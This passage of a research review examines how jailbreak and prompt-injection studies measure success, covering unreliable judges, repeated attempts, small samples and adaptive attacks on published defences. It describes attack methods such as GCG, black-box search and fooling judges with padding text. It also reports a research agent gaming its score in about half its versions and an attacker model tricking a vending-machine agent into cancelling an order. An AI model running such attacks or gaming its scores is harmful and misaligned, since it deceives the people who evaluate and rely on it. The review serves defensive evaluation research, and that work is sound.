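*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison by having several judges score the same 596 HarmBench replies. It measured precision, the share of flagged replies that people also considered harmful, and recall, the share of harmful replies that the judge flagged. A classifier trained for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general chat models had precisions between 0.81 and 0.94, but recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65.

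The attack success rate (ASR) for the same replies depends on the judge. People counted about 45% of the replies as successful. With the classifier as judge, the ASR would have been about 53% (0.45 × 0.974 recall / 0.835 precision). With the chat model that had the lowest recall, it would have been about 3%, and with any of the chat models it could not have exceeded about 36%.

### Judges under attack

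In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) were much more pessimistic about trained classifiers. They ran five attacks, including GCG and plain repeated requests, on four open models, using 100 HarmBench requests. People then labelled 6,642 of the replies that an automatic judge had counted as successful attacks, and rated only 1,437 of them (about 22%) as harmful.

The labellers counted a reply as harmful if it was an attempt to comply with the request, even if its instructions would not have worked. The researchers rechecked 90 batches of labels bought from an outside service and agreed with 95% of them about whether a reply was harmful.

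Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges on a subset of 2,746 of these replies, half of them harmful. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The HarmBench classifier, for instance, correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to plain requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's.

This coin-toss accuracy doesn't necessarily apply to judges in general, because the set contained only replies that one judge had already flagged as successful jailbreaks. It left out the easy refusals that make up most of an ordinary test. For the same reason, the study can't measure how many real jailbreaks the first judge missed. It does show that flagged replies need checking, because an ASR is calculated by counting them.

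*Break Me If You Can* (2026) reports a better result. Three judge models voted on each reply, and people confirmed 94.2% of the successes the models flagged. The difference between 22% and 94.2% may come partly from how often the attacks really worked. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of real jailbreaks and wrongly flags 10% of failures. If half of all replies are real jailbreaks, 90% of the flagged replies will be real. If only 5% are, the same judge will flag 4.5% of all replies correctly and 9.5% wrongly, so only about a third of the flagged replies will be real.

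Using several judges does not necessarily solve the problem. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their judges agreed almost unanimously but were often wrong. Judges can also favour particular models. Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on more than five million replies and found that the gap between them varied by up to 24 points even among four versions of the same Mistral model.

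This kind of bias can change which model looks safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a jailbreak by Andriushchenko and colleagues that, according to a rule-based judge, had a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, which made Haiku look less safe than Sonnet.

A judge is also a model that someone can attack. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, adding harmless-looking text around a harmful reply reversed the chat models' verdicts in 57% to 100% of cases. The dedicated classifier mostly resisted this, but a GCG search using its weights changed its verdict on 21 of 30 replies that it had confidently and correctly flagged. This is a particular danger for automated attack research, because an agent that uses a judge's verdict as its score could raise the score by finding inputs that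 confuse the judge. The token-forcing loss avoids that risk, but Liao and Sun found with AmpleGCG that a low loss does not guarantee a jailbreak.

### Repeated attempts and chance successes

If an attack succeeds in 10% of independent attempts, it has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of failing ten times in a row, and so about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Its chance of succeeding all ten times is one in ten billion. A researcher could therefore report a success rate of 10%, 65% or practically zero for the same attack, depending on whether it has to succeed in a single attempt, at least one of ten, or all ten.

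An attack with a single-attempt ASR of 10% might have an independent 10% chance of success on each attempt at any request, in which case its ASR rises with repeated attempts. Or it might succeed every time on one request in ten and never on the others, in which case its ASR is still 10% after ten attempts. The only way to distinguish the two is to repeat attempts on the same requests. Limiting the number of attempts would help against the first attack but not the second.

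More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, an attack that never works will appear to succeed on about 63% of requests after 100 attempts each, since 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63. This assumes the judge's mistakes are independent, but even a smaller false success rate would be a serious problem for the suffix generators, whose best results came from 100 or 200 attempts per request.

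Schwinn and colleagues saw this effect with Best-of-N, an attack that makes small random changes to a request and tries again, up to 10,000 times. In one comparison, it had the highest ASR of all the attacks, but the lowest after the team multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision for that attack. The correction is crude because it ignores jailbreaks that the judge missed, and because a request with several flagged replies is more likely to have produced a real jailbreak than a request with only one. If each flagged reply independently has a 22% chance of being real, a request with five of them has a 71% chance of at least one real success. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

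To study chance successes more directly, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, ran Best-of-N, PAIR and two other black-box attacks on five open models with one to 70 billion weights. They counted a prompt as successful only if ten evaluations in a row returned a harmful verdict. This lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single evaluation. PAIR's rate, for example, fell from 96% to 80%.

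Most of this drop came from randomness in the judge. A language model's temperature controls how randomly it picks its output, and at zero it nearly always gives the same answer to the same input. When the researchers set the judge's temperature to zero, requiring ten harmful verdicts made no difference to the ASR. With the temperature at one, the ten-verdict ASR of Crescendo, an attack spread over several turns of conversation, fell from 86% to 32%. Many papers do not mention the judge's temperature.

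Requiring ten verdicts in a row is a good way to find out how many of the reported successes were borderline, but it is too strict a standard for security, because an attacker often needs only one success. The attacks ranked in the same order under this rule, so random errors in the judge's verdicts may distort comparisons less than a consistent bias would. However, some of the tests used only ten prompts, and none of the attacks was a white-box search such as GCG, which Monteuuis and colleagues warn may behave differently.

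### What 40 queries can show

Even with a perfect judge, a small test gives only a rough estimate of how often an attack would succeed on other queries of the same kind. Researchers can express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

Monteuuis and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which also works when the success rate is close to 0% or 100%. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ trials, its standard form is

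$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. In *Claudini*, the agent's best program misled the safeguard model on 32 of 40 queries and the best published method on 19. With $\hat p = 0.8$ and $n = 40$, the formula gives a midpoint of about 0.77 and a margin of about 0.12, so the interval for the agent's program is roughly 65% to 90%. The interval for the published method is roughly 33% to 63%.

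The two intervals do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance in which queries the team picked. The best program from the other run succeeded on 30 queries. Its interval, about 60% to 86%, overlaps slightly with that of the published method, but two results can differ even when their intervals overlap. In a standard test, chance would produce a gap as large as that between 30 and 19 successes only about 1% of the time. Because both programs faced the same queries, a query-by-query comparison would be better, but *Claudini* gives only the totals.

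Forty queries are too few to measure the lead with any precision. The agent's program might be better by ten points or by fifty. Beyer and colleagues found tests with between 40 and 159 requests in several well-known papers, and most did not report uncertainty intervals. They acknowledge the counterargument that these experiments are expensive and that a small test is enough when the effect is large. This argument holds for the claim that an attack can work, but less well for claims that one attack beats another by a few points.

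If an attack fails in all 40 independent trials, its true success rate could still be about 7%. At a true rate of 7.2%, the probability of 40 failures would be 0.928^40, or about 5%, so any lower rate remains plausible by the usual standard. For 100 failures, the limit is about 3%. AmpleGCG-Plus failed on all 100 test requests against circuit breakers, which is consistent with its 1.9% success rate on the whole collection.

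A confidence interval accounts only for random variation in which queries were sampled. It doesn't account for a biased judge, a white-space error, or how the researchers chose which result to report.

### Choosing the winner on the test queries

For each of its two runs against the safeguard model, *Claudini* reports the version with the highest ASR on the 40 test queries. The queries were held out while the agent was working, but a version chosen for its score on them is likely to have been lucky as well as good. The reported score will therefore tend to overstate how well that version would do on new queries.

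Suppose 20 programs all have a true success rate of 70%. On 40 queries, their scores will differ by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7 points. If the scores are independent, the highest of the 20 will average about 83%, although the program that gets it is no better than the others. With only two programs, the higher score would average about 74%. The agent's versions were often closely related and were all tested on the same queries, so their scores would be correlated and the bias would be smaller.

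The size of the bias depends on how many versions the team compared, which *Claudini* does not state. Its results table describes 100 iterations per run, but its history of the first run lists 189 versions. The agent was gaming the score in about half of those, and the team may have tested only a few of the rest on all 40 queries. The team did not choose by the agent's own score alone. In that run, the 33rd version had the lowest development loss without gaming, but the team reports the 53rd, whose loss was slightly higher.

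The 47.5% for published methods is also the best result from the 33 methods the team ran. Luck could have raised that figure too, though probably by less, since the next two methods in the table scored only 40% and 30%.

Unequal tuning is a more serious problem for this comparison. The agent ran at least 100 experiments to adapt its programs to the safeguard model. *Claudini* describes tuning the published methods with Optuna for the random-token task, but mentions no tuning for the safeguard test. It also used versions of these methods without some of the parts their designers added for jailbreaks. Those parts might have made no difference against a classifier, but nobody tested this. This appears to be the kind of comparison with untuned methods that the paper itself warns against.

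The agent's programs would probably still be well ahead of the untuned methods after an adjustment for luck. If the best program's true success rate were 70%, its lead would shrink from 32.5 points to 22.5. It is unknown how that program would compare with a published method tuned for 100 rounds on the safeguard model.

The Meta-SecAlign result is much less open to these objections. For that comparison, the team did tune the published methods, using the same random-token task on which the agents had developed their programs. The version with the lowest training loss on that task, number 82, succeeded in all 50 cases against the 70-billion-parameter model. Choosing a version by training loss alone, without looking at results on Meta-SecAlign, would therefore have given the same 100%.

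Researchers can avoid this bias with little extra work by choosing a version on one set of queries and reporting its result on another, much as Shilov and colleagues did in *Heads of Security*.

### What a failed attack shows

One success proves that a weakness exists, however many other attempts failed. If an input makes a model give a dangerous answer, anyone with the same model and settings can run it again and read the result. The judge hardly matters, because a person can check one answer. Choosing the best example or using a small sample affects claims about how often an attack works or how it compares with others, but not the claim that it can work.

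The 7% limit after 40 failures applies only to the same attack, run with the same budget on similar queries. It sets no limit on how often a better attack would succeed. Beyer and colleagues describe R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG. It also resisted other attacks that aimed for the same kind of target text, but it remained vulnerable to PAIR, which relies much less on a fixed target. Testing R2D2 only with GCG and similar attacks would have made it look far safer than it was.

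Similarly, if developers harden a model with requests and target texts from a public collection and then test it on the same collection, it will appear more robust than it would against requests written in a different style. Beyer and colleagues recommend using separate sets for training and testing, and releasing new test requests regularly.

Research on attacks against image classifiers progressed partly because researchers agreed on exactly what an attacker may do, such as changing each pixel by no more than a fixed amount. Defenders could then compare results under the same conditions. Researchers have no such agreement for language models, where an attacker can send almost any text.

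A failed attack is some evidence that a defence works, provided there is good reason to think the attack was competent. The most useful check is to run the same attack on an undefended copy of the model. If it works there and fails on the defended copy, the defence probably stopped it. If it fails on both, the researchers may have made a mistake like the one with white space. They also need to report how much computation they used and how many versions they tried, because surviving five weak attempts is much weaker evidence for a defence than surviving a long search.

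## Comparison with black-box search and human testers

The suffix generator AmpleGCG-Plus failed against circuit breakers on all 100 test requests. A year later, another team attacked the same defence with a language model that learned from its failed attempts, and succeeded on every request in the team's own test set. Circuit breakers had looked strong in the earlier test because AmpleGCG-Plus was poorly suited to attacking them.

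### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

The team had four kinds of attack to choose from. The gradient attack was the original 2023 version of GCG. In the reinforcement-learning attack, an attacker model proposes an input, sees the reply and a score, and tries again. Training then makes the model more likely to propose the kinds of input that score well. In the search attack, a language model rewrites the most promising earlier inputs, with up to 800 queries to the target. For the human attack, the team held an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

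Only GCG needed gradients, but the reinforcement-learning attack often scored an input by how likely it made a chosen target text, which is much the same measure as the token-forcing loss. An attacker who sees only the model's text output could not compute that score.

The team tested each defence only with the attack most likely to work, and mostly followed the test that the defence's designers had used, so the figures cannot be used to rank the defences. The team also checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited the scoring.

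PIGuard, a detector that screens text for planted instructions, was one of the more resistant defences, but the search attack still succeeded against it in 71% of cases. Against another defence, MELON, which runs an agent twice and compares its actions, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without any information about the defence and in 95% when given its paper and code. The 19-point difference gives some idea of what an attacker gains by knowing the defence.

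Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work directly on text. They argue that small changes in wording can have large, unpredictable effects on a model, which makes the gradient a poor guide. Their experiments offer little evidence either way, because they used GCG on only one defence, an optimised safety prompt called RPO. Against RPO, GCG succeeded in 96% of cases and reinforcement learning in 98%. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* cites Nasr and colleagues as having found gradient methods the least effective, but a two-point gap on one defence cannot establish that.

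### Meta-SecAlign without gradients

Meta-SecAlign's developers reported that attacks against it succeeded 2% of the time in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent uses simulated tools such as email, calendars and bank accounts. The benchmark comes with fixed injections designed to make the agent take an unauthorised action. When Nasr and colleagues replaced these with their search attack, the success rate rose to 96%.

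The agents' programs in *Claudini* later succeeded in every case against the same model, but they had access to its gradients and only had to make it output a single word. The search attack had to make an agent take an action, such as sending a message, which is closer to what a real attacker would want.

The next table gives the results for four models with no added defence. Nasr and colleagues tested the models on 80 AgentDojo cases, which is why the fixed attack's success rate for Meta-SecAlign differs from the 2% its developers reported. The last column covers only the cases where the search succeeded.

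| Model | Fixed attack | Search attack | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

Nasr and colleagues conclude that Meta-SecAlign provides essentially no protection against adaptive attackers. That is fair for an attacker with hundreds of attempts. But the typical successful search needed more than twice as many queries against Meta-SecAlign as against Llama-3.3-70B, the model it was trained from. The extra training would help a service that could detect and block repeated attempts.

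Against GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, but the search succeeded in three-quarters of the cases. A developer who relied on the fixed attack would have wrongly judged the model secure.

### People and automated search

Nasr and colleagues compared human testers with the search attack on 29 scenarios, each a combination of a model, a defence and a task. The search succeeded in 20 scenarios (69%), while at least one person succeeded in each scenario. The best participant sometimes needed only 50 queries.

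This comparison favours the human testers, because up to several hundred of them attempted each scenario while the search ran once. If each run had an independent 69% chance of success, at least one of three runs would succeed about 97% of the time. Real runs would not be independent, but Nasr and colleagues also expect several runs to help considerably.

A crowd can succeed even when nearly all of its attempts fail. In one set of challenges, between 0.2% and 1.3% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, depending on the defence and how long the model reasoned. At 0.2%, about 1,500 independent submissions would give a 95% chance of at least one success.

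Individual testers' results were much closer to the search's. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. People put more effort into some scenarios than others, so these figures do not show whether the testers or the search were more capable.

Nasr and colleagues wrote that human testing was still valuable "at least for now". By November 2026, Anvil, a red-teaming system that Anthropic built on its Claude models, had outperformed people in some tests. It found a more severe jailbreak than human testers in 23 of 24 biosecurity tests and tied in the other, the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026). People had struggled with this kind of task. In one bounty programme for a biosecurity classifier, testers spent 430 hours over more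 than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of eight test questions, plus weaker ones for three more.

In a test on leaks of information about a model's reasoning, Anvil needed 435 requests to find the first substantial leak, while human experts had needed about 102,200. Nasr and colleagues caution against comparing people and programs by the number of queries, because a program can usually make far more of them in the same time. This hardly applies here, because Anvil was faster and needed fewer queries.

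The result does not make human testers unnecessary. Anthropic tested its own safeguards on questions it chose in advance, and a system that does well on those questions may overlook a danger they don't cover. Companies still pay outsiders to look for such dangers. Kahn (2026) reported in October, in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that the new contest offered $300,000 for ways to jailbreak models from leading AI companies.

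### Gradients compared with black-box search

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, from June 2026, compares the two approaches more directly. David Hofer, Edoardo Debenedetti and Florian Tramèr ran GCG and the black-box method Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) on the same 80 AgentDojo cases. In TAP, an attacker model writes several versions of an injection, an evaluator model scores the target's replies, and the attacker refines the best versions. The final results do not depend on the evaluator, because AgentDojo checks whether the agent carried out the action.

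On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, injections developed for a single case succeeded 44.6% of the time with TAP and 23.0% with GCG. For injections designed to work across many tasks, the rates were 45.2% and 24.1%. TAP was also faster, taking about 0.6 hours for a single-case run, compared with 1.5 for GCG, and 2.4 hours for a many-task run, compared with 21.9.

The team then replaced GCG's gradient with random guesses. On two of the four groups of tasks, random guesses succeeded in about 33% of cases and gradient-guided ones in about 25%. Both versions used the loss to choose among candidates, so the random version was not a black-box attack. The experiment suggests that the gradient was a poor source of candidates for this task, but it does not show that access to the model's probabilities was useless.

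GCG's poor results may be largely due to its target. The team had it search for tokens that made the agent announce that it would carry out the attacker's instruction, but the agent then had to call the right tool with the right details, which the loss did not measure. In *Claudini*'s test on Meta-SecAlign, producing the target text was the whole goal. The June study also used an older algorithm, so it is weak evidence about what the programs written by *Claudini*'s agents could do in the same environment.

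TAP also relied on a strong language model, GPT-5, to write its injections. When the team used the smaller GPT-5-mini instead, the success rate for injections meant to work across tasks fell from 45.2% to 10.7%, well below GCG's 24.1%. The rate for injections written for single cases fell only to 36.6%. The success of black-box search therefore depends heavily on the model that runs it, and its advantage over gradient search should grow as models improve, unless coding agents improve gradient search just as quickly.

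Unlike GCG, which is an ordinary program, an attacker model may also refuse to write attacks. GPT-5-mini often returned an empty answer, and some attacker models wrote injections that warned the target not to trust them. Changing the set-up reduced the number of empty answers, but refusals still limited the search.

Neither method did well against GPT-5. TAP succeeded in under 5% of attempts, although across four runs it succeeded at least once in 30% of the cases with injections meant for many tasks. GPT-5 often asked the user for more details instead of acting, which stopped the attack. GCG could not run on GPT-5, and the suffixes it produced using Qwen3-4B succeeded in less than 2% of cases on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

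### An agent that edits a black-box attack

AutoRISE, by Gautam and colleagues (April 2026), applies the autoresearch loop to a program that writes jailbreaks in ordinary language. Attack success makes up 60% of the agent's score. The rest rewards variety and coverage of different harms and target models, to keep the agent from repeating one successful attack.

The researchers ran the agent twice, once on four models with moderate safety training, including GPT-4.1, and once on two harder ones, GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. They then selected 200 successful prompts from each run and tested them on other models. The table compares these sets with the best of eight existing prompt collections for each held-out model.

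| Held-out model | Best existing collection | Set from moderate models | Set from harder models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37% | 88% | 43.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 42% | 65% | 41.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 25% | 23% | 40.5% |
| Grok 4 | 29% | 21% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1% | 3% | 8.5% |

Gautam and colleagues report that the prompts from moderate models averaged 40%, a lead of 17.0 points over the 23% for the single best existing collection. Excluding GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller version of a model the agent had worked on, halves the lead to 8.5 points. On Kimi-K2.5 and Grok 4, these prompts did slightly worse than an existing collection.

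The prompts from the harder models had a lower average, 36%, but did about equally well on four of the five models. Gautam and colleagues think that harder models forced the agent to find weaknesses that many models share. If so, a tester who wants attacks that transfer should develop them on a well-defended model. The evidence is only two runs, which also differed in length.

The two runs cost $116 in model query fees and took about 15 hours. The first run produced 579 successful prompts for $41, or about 7 cents each. The second run produced 258 in its first 150 rounds for $75, or about 29 cents each. When the researchers retried the prompts from the second set, individual prompts succeeded in only about 29% of repeats on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini.

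When Gautam and colleagues varied what the agent could edit, free editing had a 79% success rate late in the runs on GPT-4.1, compared with 64% for adding templates. But the best single rounds were almost equal, at 85% and 83%, so an attacker who needed just one good version would have gained little from free editing. It mainly helped keep the success rate high while the agent had to keep producing new kinds of prompts.

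### A minimum bar for defences

*Claudini* proposes requiring every new defence to survive attacks from an autoresearch loop, and argues that claims of robustness are not credible without this. It also recommends that researchers compare any new attack they propose with older attacks that an agent has tuned.

The proposal is practical because a team of defenders can run such a loop in a few days, and AutoRISE's two runs cost far less than the prizes in the human competition. It would also make tests easier to repeat. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) object that people often helped generate the attacks of Nasr and colleagues, which makes those attacks hard to reproduce or apply to many defences.

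*AutoDojo* is a test of the same kind that needs fewer resources. A language model repeatedly revises an injection, using only feedback on whether each version succeeded. Ma and colleagues used it on ten defences and found that tests with fixed attacks often greatly overstated their protection. PIGuard, for example, blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the adaptive ones succeeded. Nasr and colleagues had reached a 71% success rate against PIGuard with a different model, using a search that also used the detector's confidence score. So a defence that passes one automated test may do much worse on another that gives the attacker more information.

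*Claudini* cites Nasr and colleagues in support of its proposed minimum bar for defences, but their results also show why clearing that bar is not enough. People succeeded in nine scenarios where the automated search had failed. If those scenarios had been separate products, each would have passed an automated test and then been broken by human testers. The bar can still serve as a minimum, since Nasr and colleagues themselves consider surviving automated attacks necessary but not sufficient. Anvil's results also suggest that better agents can close some of the gap between automated and human attacks. The danger is that companies will stop testing once a defence has passed, because a pass is easy to obtain and advertise.

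Outside researchers also cannot run a gradient search on closed systems, though the developer could run the test before release or let a trusted outsider do so. The loop itself does not need gradients, as AutoRISE shows, and *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) applies autoresearch to production agents. But an agent that sees only replies gets less information from each attempt, so a failed black-box run is weaker evidence that a defence works than a failed white-box run with the same number of attempts.

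Holding an open model and a closed service to the same white-box standard without saying so would also be unfair. Anyone can run a gradient search on an open model today. For a closed service, a successful white-box attack shows what could happen if the weights leaked or a suffix transferred, and the developer has to judge how likely that is.

The third problem is that designers may tune their defences to the test. Nasr and colleagues warn against treating their attacks as a target. Developers who train a model on an agent's successful attacks may teach it to resist those attacks and little else, as happened with the model R2D2, which resisted GCG but not PAIR. *Claudini* responds that an agent can study a new defence and write a new algorithm for it, so developers have no fixed set of attacks to train against.

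The agent works towards a fixed score, so a defence could make the score less useful without becoming more secure. For example, training might make one target text very unlikely while the model could still give the same harmful answer in other words. Testers can reduce this problem by using several targets and checking the final behaviour with another kind of attack. The problem is also a reason to have people other than the defence's designers do the testing.

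*Claudini* also suggests that once agents can improve their scores on a benchmark directly, the benchmark may be more useful as an environment for developing new attacks than as a fixed test. The standard for defences would then rise as agents improve, and a defence that passed in 2026 would need testing again with the agents of 2027. Any report of a pass should therefore name the agent and state what access it had.

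These objections concern defences that pass the test. A weak defence can pass if it has been tuned to the test, but a failure still shows that the defence is weak, provided that the testers confirm that the attack worked. The proposal is therefore a sound way to reject weak defences early, but a poor way to decide that a defence is safe to rely on.

### Which weaknesses each method finds

White-box search is likely to find unreadable inputs that depend on a model's exact weights. Few people would think of such inputs, and a language model that writes fluent prose is unlikely to produce them. White-box search works best when the attacker wants a short, known output, such as a classifier's verdict. It is likely to miss attacks that depend on a sequence of actions, because the loss for one opening sentence does not measure what an agent will do next. It may also miss weaknesses in the software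 around a model, which may have no gradient.

Black-box search is better suited to testing a whole product, since it can send inputs through every filter and observe the final output. It tends to find plain-language attacks that exploit a model's tendency to follow instructions. It will probably miss unreadable inputs, and it struggles when nearly every attempt fails and the replies don't show which came closest. Its results also depend on the attacker model's abilities and refusals, so a failed search with a weak attacker is little evidence that the target is robust.

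Human testers are most useful when nobody yet knows what to look for. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) argues that automated attacks search a list of harms more thoroughly than people do, but cannot reveal harms missing from it. Gaikwad sent 75 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B in English and in five other languages. None of the English replies was unsafe, compared with 35 of the 375 replies (9.3%) in the other languages.

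This test was small, and no native speakers checked the translations or the automatic labels, so the classifier may have made more mistakes in some languages than in others. Gaikwad had the idea of testing other languages, and programs then did the translation and scoring in about two hours on one computer. Human testers can complement automated search in this way by suggesting where else to search, even if they can't match it on every item.

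All of these methods can miss a weakness because of the user tasks chosen for the test. Ma and colleagues found that injections succeeded much more often when the user told an agent to follow whatever instructions a message contained than when the user specified the action. A test with only precise requests would miss this weakness, however good the attack was.

Some defences leave an attacker few weaknesses to find. Nasr and colleagues did not test systems that make an agent plan its actions before it reads untrusted text, because in most of their scenarios an injection could not change the plan, so the attack was bound to fail. These systems handle fewer kinds of tasks, since an agent often needs to read a message before it can decide what to do. In *AutoDojo*, five defences almost completely stopped the fixed attacks, but only Progent, which restricts the actions an agent may take, also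 withstood the adaptive ones.

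## Repairing models and deciding what to publish

Developers can train a model on the attacks that broke it. When Paulus and colleagues did this with AdvPrompter, the attack almost stopped working, but it partly recovered once they retrained the attacker. The main question about any such repair is therefore how well it resists attacks the developers did not use in training.

### GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a language model trained to attack the company's other models with prompt injections. Human testers work too slowly to produce the number and variety of examples needed for training. GPT-Red sends an attack, reads the response and tries again, much as a human tester would.

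According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the attacker learned through self-play. GPT-Red and several defending models trained together on simulated tasks in which GPT-Red controlled part of what a defender read, such as the body of an email. GPT-Red earned a reward when its injection worked, and a defender earned one for resisting the injection and finishing its original task, so a defender could not do well by refusing everything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. The training used as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs, which turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant.

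The finished attacker, GPT-Red, could break nearly every model OpenAI tried, up to and including GPT-5.5. In one test, it attacked GPT-5.1 in scenarios copied from a public competition and succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI does not say how many attempts each side made, and a difference in attempts can completely change such a comparison. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

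OpenAI then used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6. On the company's hardest benchmark of direct prompt injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the best production model of four months earlier. ("Direct" usually means that the attacker writes to the model instead of planting text in something it reads.) An early version of GPT-Red had discovered a class of attack that worked about 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, but it worked less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded in 0.05% of attempts.

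The 0.05% is the least informative of these results because OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, the same attacker used in the test, although the test scenarios were new. AdvPrompter's success rate also looked very low until the attacker could adapt. OpenAI does not report retraining GPT-Red against the finished GPT-5.6, though it says further self-play uncovered new attacks that broke existing models. A low success rate per attempt also gives limited protection against a persistent attacker. If attempts were independent, 1,000 of them would have about a 39% chance of at least one success.

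The sixfold improvement is more useful evidence, but OpenAI gives only the ratio, so failures could have fallen from 60% to 10% or from 0.6% to 0.1%. OpenAI also doesn't compare GPT-5.6 with a version trained without GPT-Red's attacks, so other changes made during those four months may explain some of the improvement. The company had used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train every production model since GPT-5.3, and each release was more robust than the last. This trend is consistent with the attacks helping, but steady improvement in the rest of the training could also produce it.

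OpenAI checked whether the model had become safer only by doing less. The company reports no loss of ordinary abilities and no increase in refusals of legitimate requests, but it gives no figures.

OpenAI ran a separate automatic search for jailbreaks. The GPT-5.6 system card, which describes OpenAI's safety testing, reports that more than 700,000 GPU-hours were spent looking for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running one Nvidia A100 chip for 80 years. When someone reports a jailbreak, the company reproduces it, changes its safeguards and tests again. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in FAR.AI's July tests, which suggests that this work as a whole was effective. Those tests covered jailbreaks, so they don't measure how much GPT-Red helped against prompt injection.

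### Patches based on explanations

When a stored attack stops working after an update, testers can't tell whether the developers fixed the weakness or the attack just no longer fits the updated system. *Agent Hacks Agents* tries to solve this by storing an explanation of why each attack works, the condition that makes it possible and the evidence that would disprove the explanation. If the attack later fails, testers can check whether the condition still holds.

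An agent finds the explanations in an autoresearch loop. It must commit to an explanation before it writes the attack, so that it can't invent a reason afterwards. It runs the attack on a coding agent in an isolated environment, compares the result with the prediction, and keeps the explanation only after repeated tests confirm it. From time to time, a critic model with no memory of the work so far reviews the collection for reward hacking, gaps and weak hypotheses.

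The targets were the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, both running on models from the Chinese companies MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek. The results are therefore weak evidence of how Claude or GPT models would behave in the same tools.

On held-out cases, with one attempt each, attacks built from the explanations succeeded 47.0% of the time on average. The best competing search method, a saved attack program from AutoRISE, succeeded 32.8% of the time. The attacks that came with the three benchmarks averaged about 37% without any search, so the lead over the best available alternative was about 10 points.

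The researchers then wrote a patch for each family of explanations. One patch might check for authorisation before a sensitive action, and another might consider the combined effect of several actions before allowing the last one. The patches are added to the software around the model, so the model doesn't need retraining. Together they lowered the attack success rate on AgentHazard, a benchmark of harmful requests to coding agents, by 41.11 percentage points, from about 76% to 35%. With Llama Guard, a safeguard model that was the best general defence in the comparison, the rate was about 49%.

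The 41-point drop is probably larger than a real attacker would face. The attacks were fixed before the test, and the patches targeted the conditions those attacks relied on, yet about a third of the attacks still worked. An attacker who knew about the patches could look for a way around them. The comparison also measures only attack success, so a patch that blocked a lot of legitimate work would score well on it.

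It is also unclear how much the explanations contributed. Llama Guard screened incoming messages, while the patches could inspect what the agent was about to do. A general check on actions, written without the explanations, might have done nearly as well, but the researchers did not test one.

The experiment on the critic gives clearer evidence about method, because the discovery score alone understated the critic's value. With the MiniMax model in Claude Code, removing the critic barely changed the success rate on AgentHazard during discovery, which went from 74.00% to 72.46%. On held-out cases, the rate fell from 75.56% to 57.78%, or 16 fewer successes in 90 cases.

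This was one of 18 combinations of benchmark, agent and model, and the effect was usually smaller. Averaged over the three models, removing the critic lowered the score by 11 to 13 points on AgentHazard and by between zero and about 4 on the other two benchmarks. The requirement that each explanation include what would refute it had a more consistent effect. Without it, held-out success fell in every combination of benchmark and coding agent, by 13.36 points on average.

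### Agents that retrain the model

A coding agent can also do the repair. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. One was compliance with jailbreaks, which the agents worked on in Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion weights. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, run it for about half an hour on one GPU and receive a score. It could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions.

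The score measures how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the training closes. If the original scores $b$ on a benchmark, the trained model scores $s$ and a perfect score is 1, the share of the gap closed is

$$\frac{s-b}{1-b}.$$

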